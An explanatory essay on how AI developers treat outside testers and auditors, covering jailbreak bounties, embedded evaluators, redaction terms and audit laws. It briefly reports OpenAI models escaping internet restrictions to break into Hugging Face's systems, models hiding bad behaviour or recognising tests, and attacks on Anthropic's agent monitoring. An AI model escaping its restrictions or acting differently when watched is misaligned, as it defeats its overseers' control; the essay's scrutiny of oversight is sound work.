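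Anthropic started in much the same way, with an invitation-only programme. It then offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks of a safety system it had not yet released. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later programme, which raised the top reward to $25,000 and began with people who had taken part before. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where security researchers can submit jailbreaks that might help with cyberattacks. The Boston subway and Volkswagen also became friendlier to testers after a public dispute. When it announced the HackerOne programme, Anthropic didn't say whether submitting to it counts as the "prior authorization" that its usage policy requires.

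So far this fits the second expectation as well as the first. Developers pay for jailbreaks mostly when they have chosen the testers or the subject, and an uninvited tester who wants to study something else has to ask permission.

In January, HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised, to take no legal action, and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. This is close to the legal half of what Longpre and colleagues proposed. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes HackerOne's chief legal officer as saying that the Justice Department's promise not to prosecute security researchers "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

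In its announcement, HackerOne named no company that had adopted the new safe harbour. In its May record for Anthropic's bounty, the field for the new safe harbour is blank. That may only mean that no one filled it in, because the field for HackerOne's older security safe harbour is also blank, although HackerOne recorded Anthropic's previous disclosure programme as having the older one.

### Can developers tell testers from attackers?

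Developers have a serious reason for these rules, since a tester and an attacker can send a model the same request. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful uses of activities such as penetration testing differ in who is doing the work and "under what authorization". It therefore expects to block these activities in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. A bank has this problem too, but it can give testers dummy accounts that hold nothing worth stealing, whereas a model that explains how to attack a power station reveals the same information whoever asked.

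Developers also have to make these decisions in bulk. OpenAI combines human review with automated systems that look for possible violations, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). The automated systems can make serious mistakes about people. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI closed a security researcher's account for "cyber abuse", along with about $500 of credit. He said he had only been using it to study the software in his own Samsung television. An OpenAI researcher said that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the line was hard to draw. OpenAI restored the account 11 days after closing it and apologised, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

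The researcher was not testing OpenAI's model, so the company had no flaw of its own to hide. The case supports the developers' claim that they find it hard to tell people apart, and it also shows how their mistakes affect the people they misjudge. He was well known and his complaint caused an argument online, which may have helped him. Someone with no audience might have waited longer.

Developers can more easily tell good-faith testers from misusers when testers can identify themselves in advance. Suppose that 1,000 accounts send equally suspicious requests, and that 100 belong to testers and 900 to misusers. If the developer bans every account, it bans 100 testers, and if it bans none, 900 misusers carry on. Now suppose that universities vouch for 80 of the testers beforehand, but that ten misusers also fool them into vouching. If the developer spares those 90 accounts and bans the rest,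 it bans only 20 testers and lets only ten misusers carry on.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that universities or non-profit organisations decide who gets access, using keys that the developer could trace, and that each institution answer for any misuse by its own researchers. They worried that developers would choose only a few friendly partners. Independent testers would still need someone to vouch for them, so they also suggested an open appeals process, preferably with outside reviewers, for people who lost their accounts.

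Developers already vet testers in advance when they choose to. OpenAI vets applicants for its biology bounty, and Anthropic has a programme that relaxes some safeguards for cybersecurity professionals it has verified. Neither company can therefore argue that vetting is impossible, although vetting thousands of people would cost more, and a mistake involving biological weapons could do great harm.

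Because testers resemble attackers, a developer has good reason to block a suspicious request at once, and perhaps to suspend the account while someone investigates. The resemblance is a much weaker reason for the developer to be the only judge of a tester's good faith, or to decide when she may publish, because by then she has given her name and reported the flaw, which an attacker would have little reason to do.

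## What do AI developers do with evaluators they let in?

An invited evaluator can ask a model for help with a cyberattack without losing her account. In return, she accepts the developer's terms, which usually determine what she can test and publish. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators much more access than before, and the evaluators found weaknesses. But the companies still set most of the terms, and the public can rarely tell what a developer did about a finding.

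### Choosing the evaluator

Developers carry out most of the evaluations they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. Developers had carried out 68% of them. The same few outside organisations helped to evaluate several developers' models, and some took money from a developer whose models they helped to evaluate.

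*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside testing as it stood in December 2025. It found that developers took part voluntarily and that system cards sometimes did not name the evaluators. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators that would gain from more auditing.

Anthropic and OpenAI have turned most visibly to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to turn down the audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that has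 long campaigned about the dangers of AI.

Neither complaint shows that METR goes easy on anyone. Few people have the necessary skills, and a rule against all past connections would exclude many of them. The bigger problem is that the developer chooses its own evaluator. British banks also choose their own testers, but from a list that the Bank of England has accredited.

### The model, the access and the time

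The developer next decides which version of the model to hand over. Until recently this was often the final checkpoint, the saved version it was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing that version is too late, because developers use models internally long before releasing them. Apollo is an evaluator that studies whether models covertly work against their developers.

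Its main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models got round restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing the finished product could not have prevented this.

Evaluators also need earlier versions of a model for comparison, because the final version can look better than they did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may behave badly halfway through training and then learn to hide the signs. It cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's remarks about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI did give outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5, as well as the versions it was considering for launch, according to the Future of Life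 Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

The depth of access also affects what evaluators can learn. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only "black-box" access, meaning they sent the model requests and read its answers, much as a customer would. A developer can shape the result of such an evaluation without being dishonest. If the model refuses every dangerous request, the evaluator learns that the safeguards withstood her attempts, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. The method of questioning matters too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Such evaluations would tell an evaluator little about what a model can do as an agent with tools.

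An embedded assessment goes much deeper. The evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, with roughly an employee's access. Charnock and colleagues describe the first one at a frontier developer. In March 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. METR said some would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of the company's infrastructure, so a tester working outside the company would probably have missed them.

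OpenAI gave evaluators less access after the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated in July and August. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI had planned for two days on site, and agreed to further visits after early drafts of the report described its limitations. The evaluators spent six days on site in total, whereas testers of EU banks attack for at least twelve weeks.

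The extra visits count in OpenAI's favour, but they also show that OpenAI controlled the timing. A developer that is not obliged to hold a review can choose the date and length, and Charnock and colleagues suspect that some developers will be keener to invite evaluators when they expect good results. A favourable result also goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues observed that companies often change their systems without letting evaluators back in to check the new version.

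### What the evaluator may publish

Evaluators normally sign a confidentiality agreement before they start. Brundage and colleagues say that these contracts are written case by case and that regulators and the public rarely see them, so a reader of the report may not know what its writers had to leave out.

OpenAI's terms for GPT-5, as the Future of Life Institute summarised them, drew the line at the release date. Once the model was public, evaluators could test it like anyone else and publish without approval. Anything based on access before the release needed the company's approval first. An evaluator could therefore speak freely about the version everybody had, but needed permission to discuss what only she had seen. (METR did publish its full report.)

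A November 2026 case shows how much a company can remove from even an unusually open assessment. Between August and October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study occupied about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, and that METR held about fifteen interviews and had access to internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

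METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. The report begins by warning that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

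That reason is serious, because details of how a company trains its models faster would be valuable to its rivals, and anyone worried about the pace of AI development should not want them to spread. It is also convenient, since almost any good evidence about the speed of research will interest a competitor. METR could say that material had been redacted and describe which conclusions relied on it. This gives readers some protection, because they know that something is missing and that METR thought it mattered, but they still have to take METR's word for what the missing material showed.

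The same project revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

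In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic could have avoided this embarrassment by refusing METR access, or by giving it only the public report. British bank customers never learn this much about their own banks. The case fits the expectation that developers invite testing where they control publication, but it also shows that a developer with broad redaction rights may still allow an awkward conclusion to be published.

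### The next invitation

An evaluator who wants to return has a reason to be tactful. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and call this a potential conflict of interest. METR, for example, needs repeated access. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises in 2026, along with reviews of developers' own assessments and tests of individual models, some of them in partnership with Anthropic or OpenAI.

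A hypothetical example shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of another invitation after a mild report and a 60% chance after a harsh one. If all its reports are mild, it will get nine more evaluations on average. One harsh report now, followed by mild ones, cuts this to six. This can happen without any threat or intent to punish, if the developer finds the harsh report tiresome and is a little slower to call next time.

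Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that conflict-of-interest rules don't cover this problem. He criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. He says that it can't stop evaluators' hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation, and that its employment check overlooks recent jobs and pending job offers. In his cartoonish example, a company offers its evaluator a job at four times his salary before he finishes the evaluation.

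Developers also have reasons to keep an evaluator who criticises them. Approval from an evaluator who approves of everything is worth little, and a good evaluator may be hard to replace. Dropping a well-known one just after a critical report would also look bad. In its November reports, METR published two uncomfortable findings about a company where it hoped to go on working, which suggests that these reasons can outweigh the pressure to hold back criticism. They offer less protection to a small evaluator whose departure nobody would notice, and published reports can't show what any evaluator decided to leave out.

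### Do developers act on the findings?

The widest survey of what happens after an evaluation is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026 at the Harvard research centre. They collected 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings. They then narrowed these down in stages:

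- 211 findings were adverse. Each rested on evidence, concerned a model or developer that the researchers could identify, and described something that might be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 findings met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
- 154 of those 179, or 86%, had no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

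For a finding to count as having received a response, the company had to take a particular step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to document the step publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. Only 25 findings met these criteria.

The main weakness of the 86% figure is that companies may fix things without saying so. A developer could retrain a model the week after a critical report, mention "improved safeguards" in its next announcement, and still count as having done nothing. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR's report, note that Anthropic fixed one of the weaknesses from METR's March assessment in less than 24 hours. That fix would not have met the definition if METR alone had described it. Brundage and colleagues also say that government institutes in Britain and the United States found problems before release, which developers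 then fixed.

Some companies may have had good reasons to do nothing. Anthropic disputed that Amazon's researchers had found anything new in Fable 5, and such a reasoned rebuttal isn't a mitigation. Companies had also had only a few months to respond to reports from the summer of 2026.

But silent repairs would have to be very common for the results to be reassuring. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 of the 179 significant risks (43%) would still have had no remedy. The study doesn't show whether the true number is higher or lower. It also can't show whether invited evaluators get better results than uninvited ones, because it combines both.

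A developer that has repaired a flaw could easily announce the repair and thank the evaluator. It may hesitate because announcing it would mean admitting that outsiders found something its own staff had missed. It may also want to keep attackers from learning about the flaw, though this matters less once the repair works. As long as developers keep quiet, customers can't tell those that fix their models from those that ignore evaluators' reports, so they can't reward developers for making repairs.

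According to the study, policymakers took up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and one of these led to binding action. A developer that ignored a finding therefore had little reason to fear that a regulator would take it up.

Some individual responses have been much better than the average. For example, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring after METR's 2026 review found gaps in it. METR had worked closely with OpenAI's staff and was going to publish its findings, which may have helped. Alternatively, OpenAI may have invited METR to examine something it was already willing to fix.

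### The offers of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He offered them desks, company laptops and the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

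Amodei compared the idea to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. Gyges thought the comparison badly misleading, because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there. Anthropic can give METR the desk and laptop a bank examiner gets, but not the legal powers that prevent a bank from sending away an examiner it dislikes.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations answered the offers on 18 September with an open letter. Among them were Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Stephen Casper. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the idea and set five conditions for it:

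1. Evaluators must be independent and have full editorial control. A frontier developer may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
2. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
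4. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue after a harsh report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from some data belonging to customers and other third parties. They should also be able to talk candidly to staff one to one.

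The fourth condition most directly addresses the pressure on evaluators to secure the next invitation, although the letter leaves open who would provide the funding. A company might meet the third condition and still withhold most of the evidence. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence in November, that it might help competitors, could plausibly count as protecting intellectual property.

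### From pledge to practice

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The company also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) put the METR team at six people and set out the terms. Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

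These terms restrict Anthropic considerably more than the terms of the assessment METR published three weeks later, under which Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR had started that assessment in August, so an older agreement may explain the difference. If so, METR's next reports should contain more of the evidence.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI presented this as fulfilling the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, and did not mention Altman's September pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but argued that the arrangements fall short of that pledge.

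METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in a single training run, the company's largest of its kind so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked much like contract work, and repeated a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5bn. Goodfire reportedly declined the sale, which would have made its independence hard to defend.

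Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Under the publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for them merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell its evaluators unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from employees' careless remarks, but candid conversations are one of the main benefits of working on site, and an engineer's warning that a safeguard doesn't work may be hard to prove by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may still report the refusal.

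| Assessment in 2026 | People and time | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of Anthropic's own AI agents | Report left out some context without marking each omission |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Six days on site | The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the agreed description of scope and terms |
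| METR at Anthropic, August–October | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people, ongoing | Models, safety practices and risk management | Redactions only in preset categories, no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people, four months | Whether models subvert their developer's controls | Redactions of confidential information, but not for being unfavourable |

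Evaluators have formally gained more time and better publishing rights within a single year. Developers granted both voluntarily, after embarrassing incidents, and can decline to renew them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. So far the published terms deal mostly with access and redaction. Charnock and colleagues found that METR's report on its March assessment described no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix the weaknesses.

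## How have AI companies responded to laws that require audits?

METR can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic lets it. A law could require developers to admit an auditor every year, regardless of the last report's findings. Illinois has passed the only American law that requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits, but the requirement doesn't start until 2028, so nobody yet knows how companies will treat an auditor they can't refuse. Companies have, however, had to take positions on several proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois law, while most of the industry's lobby opposed it.

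### What the Illinois law checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500m in the previous year. The act covers risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. For example, a model might help someone make a chemical weapon or escape its developer's control.

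From 2028 each of these companies must publish a plan, called a frontier AI framework, for dealing with such risks. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model may be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies and how it uses outsiders to assess them. The company must follow its plan and hire an auditor once a year to check whether it has complied.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Auditors may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can require them to read it on company premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses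 the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally describe the kind of material removed and why. Under the text the state Senate passed, the attorney general and the state's emergency agency also receive the redacted version, although a clause on public records implies that they may sometimes hold an unredacted one.

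None of these terms requires anyone to attack a model. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to having an outside team spend four weeks before each release trying to get the model to help with a biological weapon. If the team gets only two weeks, the auditor should report a deviation, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. The act would then enforce an adversarial test, but only because the developer had promised one. If the framework says that the company "may" consult outside experts, it can pass the audit without consulting any.

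Some existing frameworks contain commitments that nobody can meaningfully audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the example "we may also solicit external expert input". The center supports the law but calls the audit it requires "relatively modest", because the auditor doesn't judge what a model can do or whether the safeguards are good enough. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem with plants' security plans in the 1990s.

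The nuclear regulator at least had to approve those plans. Under the Illinois act, the developer writes its own, and has a reason to promise less than it intends to do. It would break the law by promising four weeks of testing and delivering three, but not by delivering three weeks after making no definite promise. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication gives some protection, since anyone can compare the two versions, and a framework that omitted one of the ten topics would itself break the act.

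The penalties are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one, and $1m is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the audit duty covers. Suppose an audit costs $2m and would probably reveal something that loses the developer another $5m of business. If the fine were the only consequence of skipping its first audit, the developer would lose less money by skipping it and paying the fine.

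If a developer skipped the audit, everyone would know, because they would know that a report was due. Customers could then assume the worst, like the buyers in Grossman's apple example. The annual deadline should therefore give developers a stronger reason to hire an auditor than the fine does. It helps less with redactions in a published report, because some will be honest and readers can't tell which.

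### New York's missing clause

New York's legislature had earlier passed a similar requirement as part of its RAISE Act, a law on frontier models. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the clause was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. The center names no company, so its account doesn't establish whether Anthropic and OpenAI opposed the requirement in New York before supporting a similar one in Illinois.

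The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and a 2025 Californian law still require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, distinguishes this "self-described policy commitment" from a duty to be audited.

A bill introduced in New York on 29 July 2026, three weeks after Pritzker signed SB 315, would put an audit back. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the auditor would again check only whether a company had followed its own framework. However, the bill deals with several of the weaknesses in the Illinois terms:

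- The auditor would report where the framework is too unclear to check, which would expose phrases such as "we may also solicit".
- She would judge whether the developer's redactions to the documents it publishes were lawful, and the attorney general could inspect her full report.
- She, not the developer, would publish the summary.
- She would say whether the company's statements about catastrophic risk, and about how it manages that risk, were inconsistent with her findings.
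- From 2029 developers could hire only auditors that the state had accredited, and the state could withdraw the accreditation.

The fourth of these might have caught the difference METR found between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, if an auditor considered the speed of AI research part of the risk.

Two other states have moved more cautiously. According to a California State Assembly analysis, California's SB 813 would create a commission to write two sets of standards for AI auditors, one for legal compliance and another for companies that go substantially beyond what the law requires. Virginia has ordered officials to study whether a system of licensed auditors would work.

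### A federal draft that goes further

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would require large frontier developers to hire auditors licensed by CAISI, the federal government's centre for AI standards and testing.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes auditors with a much wider job than those in Illinois. They would check compliance with the law and assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate to reduce catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. A developer could fail even if it faithfully followed its plan, because the plan was too vague. Audits would take place twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked for one. Auditors could report violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have to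 do so if a catastrophe was imminent.

Going by DLA Piper's account, the draft doesn't expressly require anyone to attack a model, but an auditor could hardly call a safeguard adequate without evidence from attempts to get past it. She might rely on the developer's own tests, but she would then have to judge how good those tests were.

Penalties would also be much higher. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* gives a maximum of $1m per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost $365m, about 120 times the highest Illinois penalty for one violation. The draft would protect auditors from liability. It would not let the government block a model's release.

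The draft would also override state laws that regulate how companies develop AI models. DLA Piper thinks this could include the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Both the override and the audit requirement would expire after three years. If Congress had passed the draft quickly, Illinois might have had to postpone its audits, due to start in 2028, until those provisions expired. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

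The draft has had poor prospects since. In September, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that President Trump still opposed federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the solutions in an earlier House report on AI were obsolete.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed an accord on how the companies would police themselves. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. The signatories added that it might later make sense to turn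 these steps into law.

In principle, it is better to audit whether a company's controls work than whether it followed its plan. One of the controls is supposed to stop models from breaking into computer systems, and an auditor could test it by giving a model the opportunity to do so. But the company chooses both its controls and its auditor, which could be a team of attackers or an accountant with a checklist.

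Companies that break the accord face no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

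The accord set no dates, but in early December the six companies agreed to some, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

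Companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. This could be useful if the auditors help to make the standards strict enough to check. But a company could also write standards that it knows its new auditor will easily approve. The audits themselves have no deadline, so for now a company can keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor.

The four proposals compare as follows.

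| | Illinois SB 315 | New York bill, July 2026 | Federal draft, June 2026 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, audits from 2028 | In committee when introduced | Discussion draft | Voluntary |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500m revenue | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Six companies that signed |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the act and the company's own framework | Compliance with the company's own framework, and its public statements | Compliance with the law, and whether safeguards are adequate | Whether the company's own controls work |
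| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer, from an accredited list after 2028 | The developer, from a licensed list | The company |
| Who sees the result | The public, after the developer's redactions | The public in summary, officials in full | CAISI's director | A committee of the company's board |
| Maximum penalty | $1m, then $3m per violation | $1m, then $3m per violation | $1m per violation per day | None |
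| Must anyone attack the model? | Only if the framework promises it | Only if the framework promises it | Not expressly, but hard to avoid | Not expressly |

European rules are a less useful guide to audits of this kind. Cooley (2026), another law firm, compares the Illinois audit with the conformity assessments that the EU's AI Act requires for certain high-risk systems. Those assessments concern particular uses of AI rather than a frontier developer's plans for preventing catastrophes.

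### The opponents' case

NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, all trade groups for technology companies, opposed Illinois's SB 315. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to its audit clause. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, add that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers. SB 315 still passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0.

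The companies' main complaint, set out in NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), was that the act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" when nobody has agreed on any for the safety of frontier models. Nobody certifies the auditors either. A company might hire the best auditor it can find and still face a penalty if a court later decides that the audit was not good enough. NetChoice suggested dropping the clause, or first commissioning a study of whether qualified auditors exist.

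Part of this is right. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) sees real benefits in outside assessment but agrees that it is "notoriously difficult" to design tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors at first, because accountants may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the act requires.

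But an auditor in Illinois needs much less science than this objection suggests. She can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised by reading contracts, logs and minutes and interviewing the people responsible, which is ordinary work for a compliance auditor. The objection is much stronger against the federal draft, which would require auditors to judge whether the tests were good enough.

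Legislators also thought auditors were available. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill*, quotes the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, who pointed to small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms. *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* names the likely candidates as Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, or members of the AI Evaluator Forum such as METR and Transluce. A developer that wants an undemanding audit might prefer an accounting firm, which would be good at checking records but less likely to notice that a promised test was weak. The act requires auditors to have some technical expertise, but lets the developer choose among those who have it.

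Standards may also never appear if everyone waits for them. Firms have little reason to train auditors for a service that no customer has to buy. The NYU Stern center argues that the delay until 2028 gives companies and auditors enough time, and that the law will speed up the work. New York's bill offers a compromise in which developers choose their auditors freely for the first few years while the state decides whom to accredit.

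TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee that the law would force private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations". Auditors will have to use judgement, because the law requires them to decide whether a company has "substantially" complied and whether a deviation is "material". How much judgement they need depends mostly on the developer, which can make audits less subjective by writing a more precise framework. An auditor can check whether a developer did the four weeks of testing it promised, but has to form an opinion about whether it did "appropriate" testing.

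NetChoice also complained about vague terms, but this part of its testimony was careless. It attacked a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of risks to children that depended on emotional distress, but neither is in the text the Senate had passed the week before. The text does include a third term it criticised, "meaningful human oversight", which the act doesn't define.

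Developers' fear for their trade secrets is reasonable, because an auditor who works for several developers could unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. The legislature largely met this objection by letting developers require confidentiality and restrict note-taking and copying. But an auditor who couldn't take notes would find it close to impossible to do a study like METR's of Anthropic's research.

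NetChoice's economic arguments are the weakest. It warned that the audits would hurt start-ups most and drive AI development out of Illinois. But a start-up doesn't need an audit if it and its affiliates together have less than $500m in revenue. Latham & Watkins also reads the act as covering companies that merely make a model available in the state, so a large developer wouldn't avoid the audits by moving away.

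### Why would a developer support its own audit?

Anthropic and OpenAI supported SB 315 throughout its passage. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, said that "enforceable accountability" mattered more as models became more powerful. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI's description of SB 315 as one of the strongest laws of its kind. The companies may have been sincere, but they also had other reasons to support the law.

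The Illinois audit requirement will cost both companies little. The law firm Latham & Watkins tells developers who already comply with the California and New York laws that they need no significant new spending for more than a year. Both companies already let outsiders examine them in ways that go well beyond what the Illinois auditor can demand. If a full audit cost $5m a year, it would take 1% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $500m, and 0.05% if it were $10bn.

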